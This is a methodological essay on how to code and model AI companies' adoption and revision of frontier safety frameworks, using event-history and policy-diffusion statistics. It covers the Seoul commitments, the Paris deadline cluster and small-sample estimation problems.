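Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They point out that, without changelogs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish sensible adaptation from weakening. A coder can avoid part of that problem by coding a commitment as weaker when it applies in fewer situations or requires the company to do less, without judging whether the change was wise.

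Anthropic is the clearest case. In version 2.2, it described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. Since version 3.0, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. One is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors and needs time to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case and needs time to match them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing.

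Anthropic justifies the revision as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. Even if that is right, the new text binds Anthropic in fewer situations than the old one. The revision also added duties, including published reports on the risks of its models and outside review of those reports, and coding it only as "weakened" would leave them out.

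OpenAI said version 2 of its framework focused more sharply on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for reducing them. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now release "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. It would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also moved the risk of manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a contemporary review, found the new version clearer and better structured, and welcomed its coverage of misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

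The Future of Life Institute's panel made the broadest charge. In its Summer 2026 index, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns, so the panel's judgement needs checking against the framework texts.

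The texts support the panel on Anthropic, and Fortune's account supports it on OpenAI. The other two cases are harder. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still allows external deployment only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. However, that body may take into account that other public models are just as capable and less well protected, so the condition becomes easier to meet as rivals' safeguards weaken.

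Google DeepMind attributes its revisions to experience with earlier versions and to evolving best practice. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest revision as a strengthening because the company now tracks some risks earlier and commits to tighter security.

Meta's new framework also still sets a condition for developing models at the "critical" level. The prescribed measure is "Develop with Mitigations", and development may proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". The company has added material, such as a section on loss of control and a promise to publish a safety report with each major release. That description and the panel's criticism can both be accurate because they concern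 different parts of the framework.

xAI's revision is harder still to classify. Its final version replaced the draft's placeholder capability thresholds with a limit on how often the model may answer restricted questions. To AI Lab Watch, this left the framework without thresholds. But the placeholders committed xAI to nothing, and the new limit is a real number. Capability thresholds therefore went from provisional to absent, while the framework as a whole went from non-binding to binding.

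All of these codes describe documents, and a company's conduct can change in the opposite direction. In August 2026, 16 months after loosening its written rules, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence about safety. A researcher studying whether companies pause training needs a separate record of pauses.

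### Telling a substantive revision from an editorial one

Companies' own labels are a poor guide to how much a revision changes. Anthropic called version 2.2 of its framework a "minor revision" because it amended a footnote, but the amendment removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of the company's security standards had to protect against.

1. Compare each version with the one before it, using saved copies. Ignore version numbers, titles, labels such as "minor" and the dates on web pages.
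2. Look for changes in six places: the risks covered, the thresholds, the required safeguards, the halting conditions, the testing rules, and the arrangements for oversight and publication.
3. Code the revision as substantive if the coder can describe, in one sentence, a situation in which the two versions require different conduct. Otherwise it is editorial.
4. For each of the six places, record whether the commitment became stronger, weaker or merely different. If some became stronger and others weaker, code the whole revision as "mixed".
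5. Copy out the old and new sentences, and the company's stated reason if it gave one.
6. Double-code every revision, as for first adoptions, and mark unresolved disagreements "unclear".

The table applies the rule to six revisions.

| Revision | Main changes | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
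| Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Weaker |
| Anthropic 3.1 | Rewords the threshold for automated AI research | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside review | Stronger |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Adds a lower tier of thresholds and raises the security standard | Stronger |
| Meta 2 | Adds loss of control and safety reports; allows development at the critical level with mitigations | Mixed |

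Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy is a difficult case for the test. The wording in version 3.0 could mean that AI had doubled either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Productivity could double without progress doubling, so a coder who had read the old text as referring to productivity would see a real change. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

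By this rule, 12 of the 14 revisions are substantive. The other two are Anthropic's version 3.1 and Meta's version 1.1, which someone still has to compare with the original. None of the 14 is clearly editorial, so most editorial changes will probably come from web pages. California's law now requires the companies it covers to justify material changes publicly, so their reasons should become easier to find.

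### Four ways to code the history

The simplest choice is to record **the first event only**, with one row per company or one row per period at risk.

| Company | Enters | First adoption | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 July 2023 | 17 May 2024 | 1 |

This coding can show which companies adopted a framework early, late or never. METR's list provides twelve events, no company dominates them, and later revisions cannot affect the result. But the coding treats Anthropic's 2023 policy and Cohere's 2025 framework as the same kind of event.

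Political scientists studying American states noticed that two states could both count as adopters of a policy while having laws with quite different contents. Glick and Hays (1991), in *Innovation and Reinvention in State Policymaking*, examined how living-will laws changed as they spread, a process they call reinvention. For AI safety frameworks, reinvention includes a late adopter's departures from earlier frameworks, such as Cohere's rejection of catastrophic-risk thresholds, and an early adopter's revisions of its own text.

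Revisions are coded as repeated events. A company enters the risk set for its first revision when it publishes a framework, and for its second when it makes the first.

| Company | From | To | Revision number | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 4 February 2025 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher can use these rows to test possible triggers for revisions, such as a new model, a rival's revision or an approaching law. The four histories contain 14 events, but Anthropic accounts for more than half. Up to 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, the four companies made 13 revisions in 8.5 company-years. That is 1.5 revisions per company-year, or 1.0 without Anthropic. A model of these data would mostly explain Anthropic's revisions, and adjusting its standard errors for repeated observations of the same company works badly with only four companies.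 Treating revisions as repeated events also gives a change of oversight rules the same weight as the rewrite of February 2026.

Coding separate events for each component solves that last problem. Each company then has a separate event history for each component. Boehmke's *Approaches to Modeling the Adoption and Diffusion of Policies with Multiple Components* (2009) sets out ways to analyse policies whose parts governments can adopt at different times.

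| Company | Component | From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Manipulation as a tracked risk | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | Dropped |

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped it from its own. A repeated-event file would show two similar revisions, while the component file shows the companies moving in opposite directions. Similarly, Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025, and Google DeepMind widened its own in April 2026.

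METR's nine elements and twelve companies give 108 possible histories, but much less information than 108 independent histories would, because most companies adopted their elements on a single day in a single document. Later changes are the informative events, and the four histories contain at least five changes to the risks covered: Anthropic's threshold for AI research, OpenAI's removal of manipulation, Meta's addition of loss of control, and Google DeepMind's additions of manipulation and of deceptive alignment (models that hide their real aims), which Google DeepMind (2025) covered in version 2.0. Five events are enough for a description but not for a regression on each component.

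A **multi-state model** follows each company as it moves between conditions, here none, draft, framework, strengthened, weakened and withdrawn. The hazard of moving from state a to state b is

h_ab(t) = P(in state b at t | in state a at t − 1)

Each company can be in only one state at a time, so revisions that strengthen some commitments and weaken others need a tie-breaker. The halting condition is the best choice because it distinguishes frameworks from ordinary corporate governance. "Weakened" then means the company has promised to halt in fewer situations than before.

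| Company | From state | To state | Entered old state | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework | Weakened | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 |

Researchers can use this coding to study how long commitments keep their original strength and whether early adopters weaken theirs sooner. The six states allow 30 kinds of transition, but the data contain only four. On METR's list, eleven companies went from "none" to "framework", and xAI went from "none" to "draft" and then to "framework". If one accepts the panel's judgement, four companies also went from "framework" to "weakened", which makes 17 transitions.

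The panel assessed five companies with frameworks, and their records allow an estimate of the hazard of weakening. The date of Google DeepMind's weakening is interval-censored because the panel did not identify which version introduced it. If it was version 3.1, there were four weakenings in the 7.6 company-years that the five companies spent with their original halting promises, so the hazard is 4/7.6, or 0.52 a year. If it was version 2.0, the hazard is 0.62. The 95% interval around the lower figure runs from about 0.14 to 1.3. Counting only the two better-supported cases, Anthropic and OpenAI, reduces the estimate to 0.25. The panel did not assess Amazon, G42, Magic or Microsoft, so the later states of their frameworks are unknown and should not be coded as "unchanged" by default.

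No company on METR's list is known to have withdrawn its framework without replacing it, but withdrawal is still worth keeping as a state in the coding scheme. Volden (2016), in *Failures: Diffusion, Learning, and Policy Abandonment*, treats the abandonment of a policy as a separate event, which governments may learn from one another just as they learn to adopt. AI companies may be learning from one another in the same way to abandon unilateral promises to pause. OpenAI loosened its release rules in April 2025, and Anthropic and Meta changed theirs about six weeks apart in early 2026. The timing is consistent with imitation, but also with a shared response to competition or to the new laws, and there are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

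Of the four outcomes, therefore, only first adoption has enough events for even a simple statistical model. The version table and component codes are still worth collecting from the start, because companies replace files and old texts become harder to find. For now, the later changes are best presented as a timeline for each company, with the old and new wording side by side.

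## Fitting a diffusion model to about twenty companies

The usual regression for first adoptions is the model political scientists use to study how policies spread between American states. It estimates how much a company's characteristics and its peers' behaviour change its chance of adopting a framework in a given month. Twenty signatories and the twelve frameworks on METR's list are very little data for such a model.

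### One row per company and month

The model uses the company rows described earlier, with months as the periods:

logit h(i,t) = a(t) + b · x(i,t−1) + c · p(i,t−1)

where h(i,t) is the hazard for company i in month t. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(h / (1 − h)), and using it keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

The baseline, a(t), covers whatever affects all companies in month t, such as a summit or a new law. A researcher can give each month its own value or fit a smooth curve over time.

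The coefficient b measures the effect of a company characteristic x, such as revenue. The value of x comes from the month before because a cause has to precede its effect. Berry and Berry also used earlier values in their study of state lotteries, partly because a new lottery brings in money. A state's finances in the year of adoption could therefore be a result of the lottery instead of a reason for it.

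The last term makes this a diffusion model. p(i,t−1) is the share of company i's peers that had adopted by the end of the previous month, and c measures how strongly that share affects the hazard. If companies imitate their peers, c should be positive.

Suppose a company has a 2% chance of adopting a framework in a given month when none of its peers has one, and that c is 2. If half its peers have adopted, the log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.72 and raises the hazard to 5.3%. If all its peers have adopted, the hazard is 13%.

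These four rows are real, and the peers are the other fifteen original signatories. Unless stated otherwise, here and below, documents on METR's list count as frameworks and xAI's draft counts as its adoption.

| Company | Month | Peers with a framework by the previous month | Adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January 2025 | 4/15 | 0 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 4/15 | 1 |
| Mistral | February 2025 | 4/15 | 0 |
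| Mistral | March 2025 | 10/15 | 0 |

The thirteen original signatories that had no framework at Seoul produce 169 such rows between June 2024 and December 2025. Seven of the rows, or 4%, contain an adoption.

### What the model has shown about states and employers

Berry and Berry's lottery study covers 27 adoptions. It uses a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one and usually leads to the same conclusions. The model includes the number of neighbouring states with a lottery, as well as the state's finances, income, religious make-up and party control, and two variables for the election cycle.

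Neighbours had the strongest effect when a state already had other reasons to act. For a state with average finances in the year after an election, having four neighbours with lotteries instead of none raised the predicted probability of adoption from 0.001 to 0.022. In an election year, the same difference raised it from 0.013 to 0.110. The model had no separate term for this interaction. It results from the shape of the probit curve, on which the same change in a predictor raises a small probability more if it starts higher.

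They expected states where one party controlled the whole government to adopt lotteries more readily, but states with divided control were more likely to adopt them. After seeing this result, they argued that a united government can raise taxes and has less need of a lottery.

Sociologists have used event histories to study companies' internal practices too. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, followed 52 organisations to study how civil rights mandates affected the spread of due-process procedures for employees. Dobbin and Sutton analysed 279 organisations and found that changes in federal employment law led them to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. As these departments became established, middle managers stopped linking them to the law and justified them in purely economic terms.

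That last finding suggests that the reasons companies later give for adopting a framework may be unreliable. An executive interviewed in 2027 may describe a document written for the Paris deadline as good business practice, and may believe it. The dataset should therefore record the reason a company gave when it adopted the framework.

*Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page on two of Edelman's later papers, explains that organisations responded to civil rights law in many ways, and that some responses spread because they were successful symbols of effort against discrimination. Safety frameworks could spread for the same reason. A positive peer effect would then show only that companies copy a symbol of effort, especially if the study counts any document that a company calls a framework.

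### What carries over to AI companies

The row structure and the practice of measuring causes before their effects carry over easily, but the peer term is harder to transfer.

American states have fixed borders, so a state's neighbours are easy to list. Berry and Berry still had to defend using neighbours. They considered predefined regions, which they found arbitrary, and regional leaders, for which they had no data. They settled on shared borders partly because people can cross a border to buy a lottery ticket, which puts pressure on the state losing the money.

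No comparable rule exists for AI companies. A company's peers could be everyone who made the same promise, companies in the same country, or fellow members of an industry body. The table shows the share of peers with a framework at the end of January 2025 under each definition. In the last column, a company's peers are the other companies with the same Frontier Model Forum status (member or non-member), based on the six members that Wang and colleagues list.

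| Company | Other original signatories | Same home country | Same Forum status | Published in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4/15 = 0.27 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Yes |
| xAI | 4/15 = 0.27 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 1/9 = 0.11 | Yes (draft) |
| G42 | 4/15 = 0.27 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 | Yes |
| Samsung | 4/15 = 0.27 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/9 = 0.11 | No |
| Mistral | 4/15 = 0.27 | No peers | 1/9 = 0.11 | No |

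Samsung has the highest possible share of peers under one definition and a low share under another. Mistral has no peers in its own country, so the researcher must either drop it or invent a value. Defining peers by geography, the most common choice in the literature, would make the results depend heavily on whether a company has one compatriot among the signatories.

The population also changes, because companies, unlike states, can be acquired or lose their staff. Removing Inflection from the list of peers raises the value in the first column from 4/15 to 4/14, even though no company has published anything new. A researcher should fix the peer group in advance and keep companies in it after they adopt a framework, since they are still examples to others.

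The shortage of events is the most serious difference. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. For each policy, they fitted a model to the early years, then refitted it each time they added another year with adoptions. The estimated effect of neighbours changed substantially, and sometimes changed sign, when fewer than about 20 states had adopted. They did not try to fit models to the first four years with adoptions, because the estimates varied wildly and some could not be calculated.

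The statistical significance of the neighbour effect did not always stabilise as the number of adopters grew. For a policy protecting victims of sex crimes in court, the effect was insignificant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 and regained it by 48. Only 22 of the 83 policies ever showed a significant neighbour effect.

As peer reviewers, Mallinson and Jansa have seen studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50. Twelve frameworks would be at the top of that range. Mallinson and Jansa set no minimum and consider early studies worthwhile, as long as the conclusions are about early adopters and not about diffusion in general. That seems right, but their results give good reason to distrust any peer effect estimated from twelve frameworks, whether or not it is significant.

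### How many explanations seven events can support

In a logistic regression, the number of adoptions limits how many explanations a researcher can test, much more than the number of rows does. Splitting each month into days would turn 169 rows into thousands, but there would still be only seven adoptions.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per variable. By that rule, seven adoptions are too few for even one variable, and METR's twelve are enough for only one. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) found little evidence for the rule. One of the earlier simulation studies it reviewed supported the rule, another found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and a third found problems even above ten. Berry and Berry's study had 27 adoptions and seven variables, so it would not meet the rule.

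Small samples are still risky without the rule. In van Smeden and colleagues' own simulations with six to ten events per variable, ordinary estimates exaggerated the true effect by 8% on average and by 31% in the worst case. One explanatory variable is a sensible limit for the thirteen signatories, which leaves no room for both a peer effect and a company characteristic.

Small samples are also prone to separation, which occurs when a variable perfectly predicts the outcome for some of the companies. Of the thirteen signatories, three (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. All three published by the close of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, as did four of the ten non-members. The odds of publishing among members are therefore 3 to 0, and the best-fitting coefficient on membership is infinite. Software may report a huge coefficient with a huge standard error,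 and the values may differ between programs.

Researchers have often responded by dropping the variable. Zorn (2005), in *A Solution to Separation in Binary Response Models*, points out that this can mean leaving out a clearly important one, and recommends penalised likelihood instead. The method, which the statistician David Firth developed, replaces the likelihood L(β) with

L*(β) = L(β) × |I(β)|^½

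where I(β) is the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients β. At extreme values of β the data contain very little information, so the penalty pulls the estimate back towards zero and keeps it finite. In van Smeden and colleagues' simulations, it reduced the average exaggeration from 8% to 0.4%.

With one yes-or-no variable, Firth's method amounts to adding half a company to each cell of the table. Forum members then have odds of 3.5 to 0.5 and non-members 4.5 to 6.5, which gives an odds ratio of 10.1. This estimate is usable, but it depends heavily on the amount added. Adding a quarter of a company instead would give an odds ratio of 19.

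The penalty can reverse the direction of an effect. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the example of war between nuclear powers. The data contain no wars in 805 yearly observations of such pairs, and 62 wars in about 455,000 observations of other pairs. Adding a half to each cell makes the estimated rate of war about four and a half times as high for nuclear pairs as for other pairs.

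The same thing can happen in a file of 169 company-months. Suppose a column marks five rows as falling just after a merger, and adoptions occur in none of those rows and in 7 of the other 164. Adding the halves changes the shares to 0.5/6, or 8.3%, and 7.5/165, or 4.5%, so mergers appear to encourage adoption. Beiser-McGrath recommends a different penalty, a Cauchy prior centred on zero, which keeps the estimate on the side that the data favour. With so few events, a researcher should report the estimates from both penalties.

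Some researchers would also want a separate constant for each company, to account for unmeasured characteristics. An ordinary logit would then drop the six companies that never adopted, which account for 114 of the 169 rows. Cook, Hays and Franzese (2018), in *Fixed effects in rare events data*, use penalised likelihood to keep such cases. With thirteen companies, though, the model would have more constants than adoptions, and the estimates would depend mostly on the penalty.

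Exact tests avoid both the infinite estimates and the reliance on large samples. Fisher's exact test takes the number of publishers as given and lists every way of dividing them between two groups. For Forum membership, the two-sided p-value is 0.19. If membership made no difference, a split at least as unlikely as the real one would occur about one time in five. The test handles only one explanation at a time, so it cannot separate Forum membership from size or nationality. This matters here because all three members at risk are very large American companies.

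### Imitation or a shared deadline

Six of the seven adoptions fell between 3 and 11 February 2025. If the seven dates had fallen at random over the 266 days from Seoul to the close of the Paris summit, the chance of at least six falling in the last nine days would be about one in 100 million. Some of the dates still need confirming, but moving one or two by a few days would not make the cluster look accidental.

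We cannot tell from the cluster itself what caused it. Companies may have published because their rivals did, or because they had all promised to publish by the same date.

In monthly data, the six February adoptions are tied. Meta published on 3 February and Cohere on 11 February, but both have a peer term of 4/15 because the term covers adoptions only through the end of January. It therefore cannot capture any influence of Meta on Cohere.

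If each month has its own baseline, a(t), and every company's peers are the other fifteen signatories, no amount of data of this kind can determine c. All companies at risk in a month have the same peer share, p(t−1), so raising c and lowering a(t) to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged.

Monthly baselines also discard most of the data. Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, warn that a separate constant for each period perfectly predicts the outcome in periods without an event, so a logit has to drop those periods. Among the thirteen signatories, adoptions occurred only in June 2024 and February 2025, so dropping the other 17 months leaves 25 of the 169 rows.

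A smooth time trend avoids these problems, but it cannot fit a nine-day spike, so the peer term will absorb some of the deadline's effect. The result can be misleading, as daily data show.

| Period | Peers with a framework | Company-days at risk | Adoptions | Adoptions per 1,000 company-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 to 3 February 2025 | 3/15 to 4/15 | 3,123 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 to 11 February 2025 | 5/15 to 9/15 | 77 | 5 | 65 |
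| 12 February to 30 November 2025 | 10/15 | 1,752 | 0 | 0 |

A framework takes longer than a week to write and approve, so Meta's publication can hardly explain the 19-page framework that Cohere published eight days later. Comparing only the first two rows would therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the daily hazard rose a hundredfold after Meta published.

The third row also counts against simple imitation. The share of peers with a framework was at its highest, yet no other company published one. If rivals' frameworks were the main pressure, companies should have kept publishing after the summit. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the six companies still without a framework may have been the least open to any pressure. Overall, the pattern fits a deadline better than imitation.

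Companies could also have influenced one another without waiting to see a finished document. Each signatory knew that fifteen others had made the same promise, and a company may have published because it expected to look bad if it were the only one without a framework. This kind of peer influence works through expectations, so a column of past adoptions does not measure it.

The economist Charles Manski identified the general difficulty, which he calls the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski observes that people in the same group tend to behave alike, which may be because they respond to the group's behaviour or because they share characteristics or circumstances. The name comes from the way a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who did not know how mirrors work could not tell from the movements alone which was causing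 the other to move.

Manski, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows that a researcher must know the composition of the groups in advance. Even then, separating the explanations is difficult or impossible if the variables that define the groups also determine the variables that directly affect the outcome. Home country is an example. Every American signatory at risk in January 2025 had the same peer share, 3/8, so that month's data cannot separate the effect of having American peers from the effect of being American.

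Companies that faced the same rivals but not the same deadline would help separate the two influences. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul and had not published a framework by June 2026, although they could read the same frameworks as everyone else. This suggests that rivals' frameworks are not enough by themselves. Naver, which did sign, published almost eight months before the deadline, when only three other signatories had frameworks, which shows that a signatory did not need an imminent deadline. Three companies can't settle the question, particularly since the two that never signed are both Chinese.

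Some diffusion studies use pairs, or dyads, as the unit of analysis. With companies, each row would record whether one company moved towards another's policy, so the model could include characteristics of the pair, such as whether the two are direct competitors. Gilardi and Füglister used this approach to study health-insurance subsidies in the 26 Swiss cantons.

Analyzing pairs of companies would mostly make the framework data look larger than it is. A company that adopts a framework in February 2025 becomes more similar to all four signatories that already had one, so its one decision counts as four acts of imitation. Counted this way, the seven adoptions become 27.

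*Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) showed that the usual dyadic model severely overstates imitation. Later adopters appear to copy early ones even when they act independently, because only a company that has already adopted can be copied. Three of the four early signatories are American, so the model's estimates would suggest that companies prefer to imitate American ones.

Boehmke proposes keeping only the pairs in which imitation was possible. This removes the bias he identified, but with a yes-or-no outcome it cannot show whom a company followed. When Amazon published, for example, it became equally similar to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver. Comparing the documents' wording and elements would be more informative.

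### American and other headquarters

Comparing how likely American and other signatories were to publish by the Paris deadline shows how much the coding decisions matter when there are so few companies. The comparison uses the Seoul text's definition of a company's home government, which in AGORA's copy is based on where the company is headquartered.

Of the thirteen signatories without a framework at Seoul, six have American headquarters: Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The other seven are Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. If xAI's draft counts, and the deadline is the summit's last day, four of the six American companies published on time and three of the seven others did. The odds ratio is

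(4/2) / (3/4) = 2.7

so the odds of publishing were 2.7 times as high for the American companies. The table repeats the calculation with other defensible codings. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test and are two-sided.

| Coding | American | Other | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's draft counts | 4 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| xAI's draft does not count | 3 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
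| xAI's draft and IBM's post count | 5 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| xAI's draft counts, deadline 10 February | 4 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 5.0 | 0.29 |
| xAI's draft does not count, deadline 10 February | 3 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| xAI's draft and IBM's post count, deadline 10 February | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| Coding rule proposed earlier | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 6.0 | 0.27 |

The first two rows differ only in one company's document, but the odds ratio falls by half. Moving the deadline by a day affects only Cohere and nearly doubles the odds ratio. IBM's post is dated 7 February, so if it counts as a framework, it met either deadline.

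The self-label rule that counts IBM's post would also count Samsung's on-device framework, which is undated. If Samsung's framework was out in time, leaving it out would overstate the American lead, because including it changes the third row to 5 of 6 against 4 of 7 and lowers the odds ratio from 6.7 to 3.8.

The odds ratio ranges from 1.3 to 12.5 across the codings. Every coding puts American companies ahead, but the codings are not independent evidence, since they use the same thirteen companies and mostly the same documents. None of the p-values is below 0.05. For the first row, the exact 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.18 to 47, which is compatible with a large American lead, no difference, or a large lead for the other companies.

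The test also could not have detected much. With seven publishers among the thirteen companies, a higher publication rate among American companies would have been significant only if all six of them had published. The American odds would then have been 6 to 0, and an ordinary logit would have failed because of separation.

The thirteen companies are the entire group of interest, not a sample from a larger one, so the difference between 4 of 6 and 3 of 7 is real as a description. The test only helps judge whether so small a difference needs an explanation. This one does not (p = 0.59), but that result is not evidence that headquarters made no difference.

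### What to report

The researcher should choose a preferred coding before calculating any results, then publish its results alongside those from every other defensible coding. Someone who chose after seeing the table above could report either almost no difference or a twelvefold one, and could defend each coding decision behind either result. With the full table, readers can see that kind of selection and which documents to examine to resolve the disagreement.

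The codebook needs to contain the rules, the evidence they require and the date the search ended. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is a good model. Each of their indicators is an exact excerpt from the commitments. They also explain that a score of 0 means their search did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company had done nothing.

The data file should have one row per document, with the date ranges, quoted sentences and saved copies recommended earlier. A program can build a second file of company-months from the first, and should be shared with both files. Other researchers can then change one decision, such as the date for xAI, and rerun the analysis.

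A researcher who still wants a regression should use one explanatory variable, a simple time trend and penalised estimation, and report the exact test beside it. The report should also state how many adoptions the model includes and name the companies that made them. Pooling frameworks with other practices, such as the bug bounties and safety reports that Wang and colleagues scored, would add events but not companies, so the same few companies would drive all the results.

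For most questions, describing when companies published their frameworks is more useful than fitting a model. The cluster of publications around the Paris summit is visible without one, and it provides almost all the evidence for a deadline effect.

Comparing similar companies can then suggest why some published frameworks and others did not. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both based in Abu Dhabi, made the same promise on the same day, but only G42 published a framework, a detailed one produced with help from SaferAI. Naver and Samsung are both South Korean, but Naver sells large general-purpose models while Samsung's document covers AI on its own devices. Outside help and product type are plausible explanations, which a researcher could test by interviewing the people who wrote the documents or by comparing their drafts.
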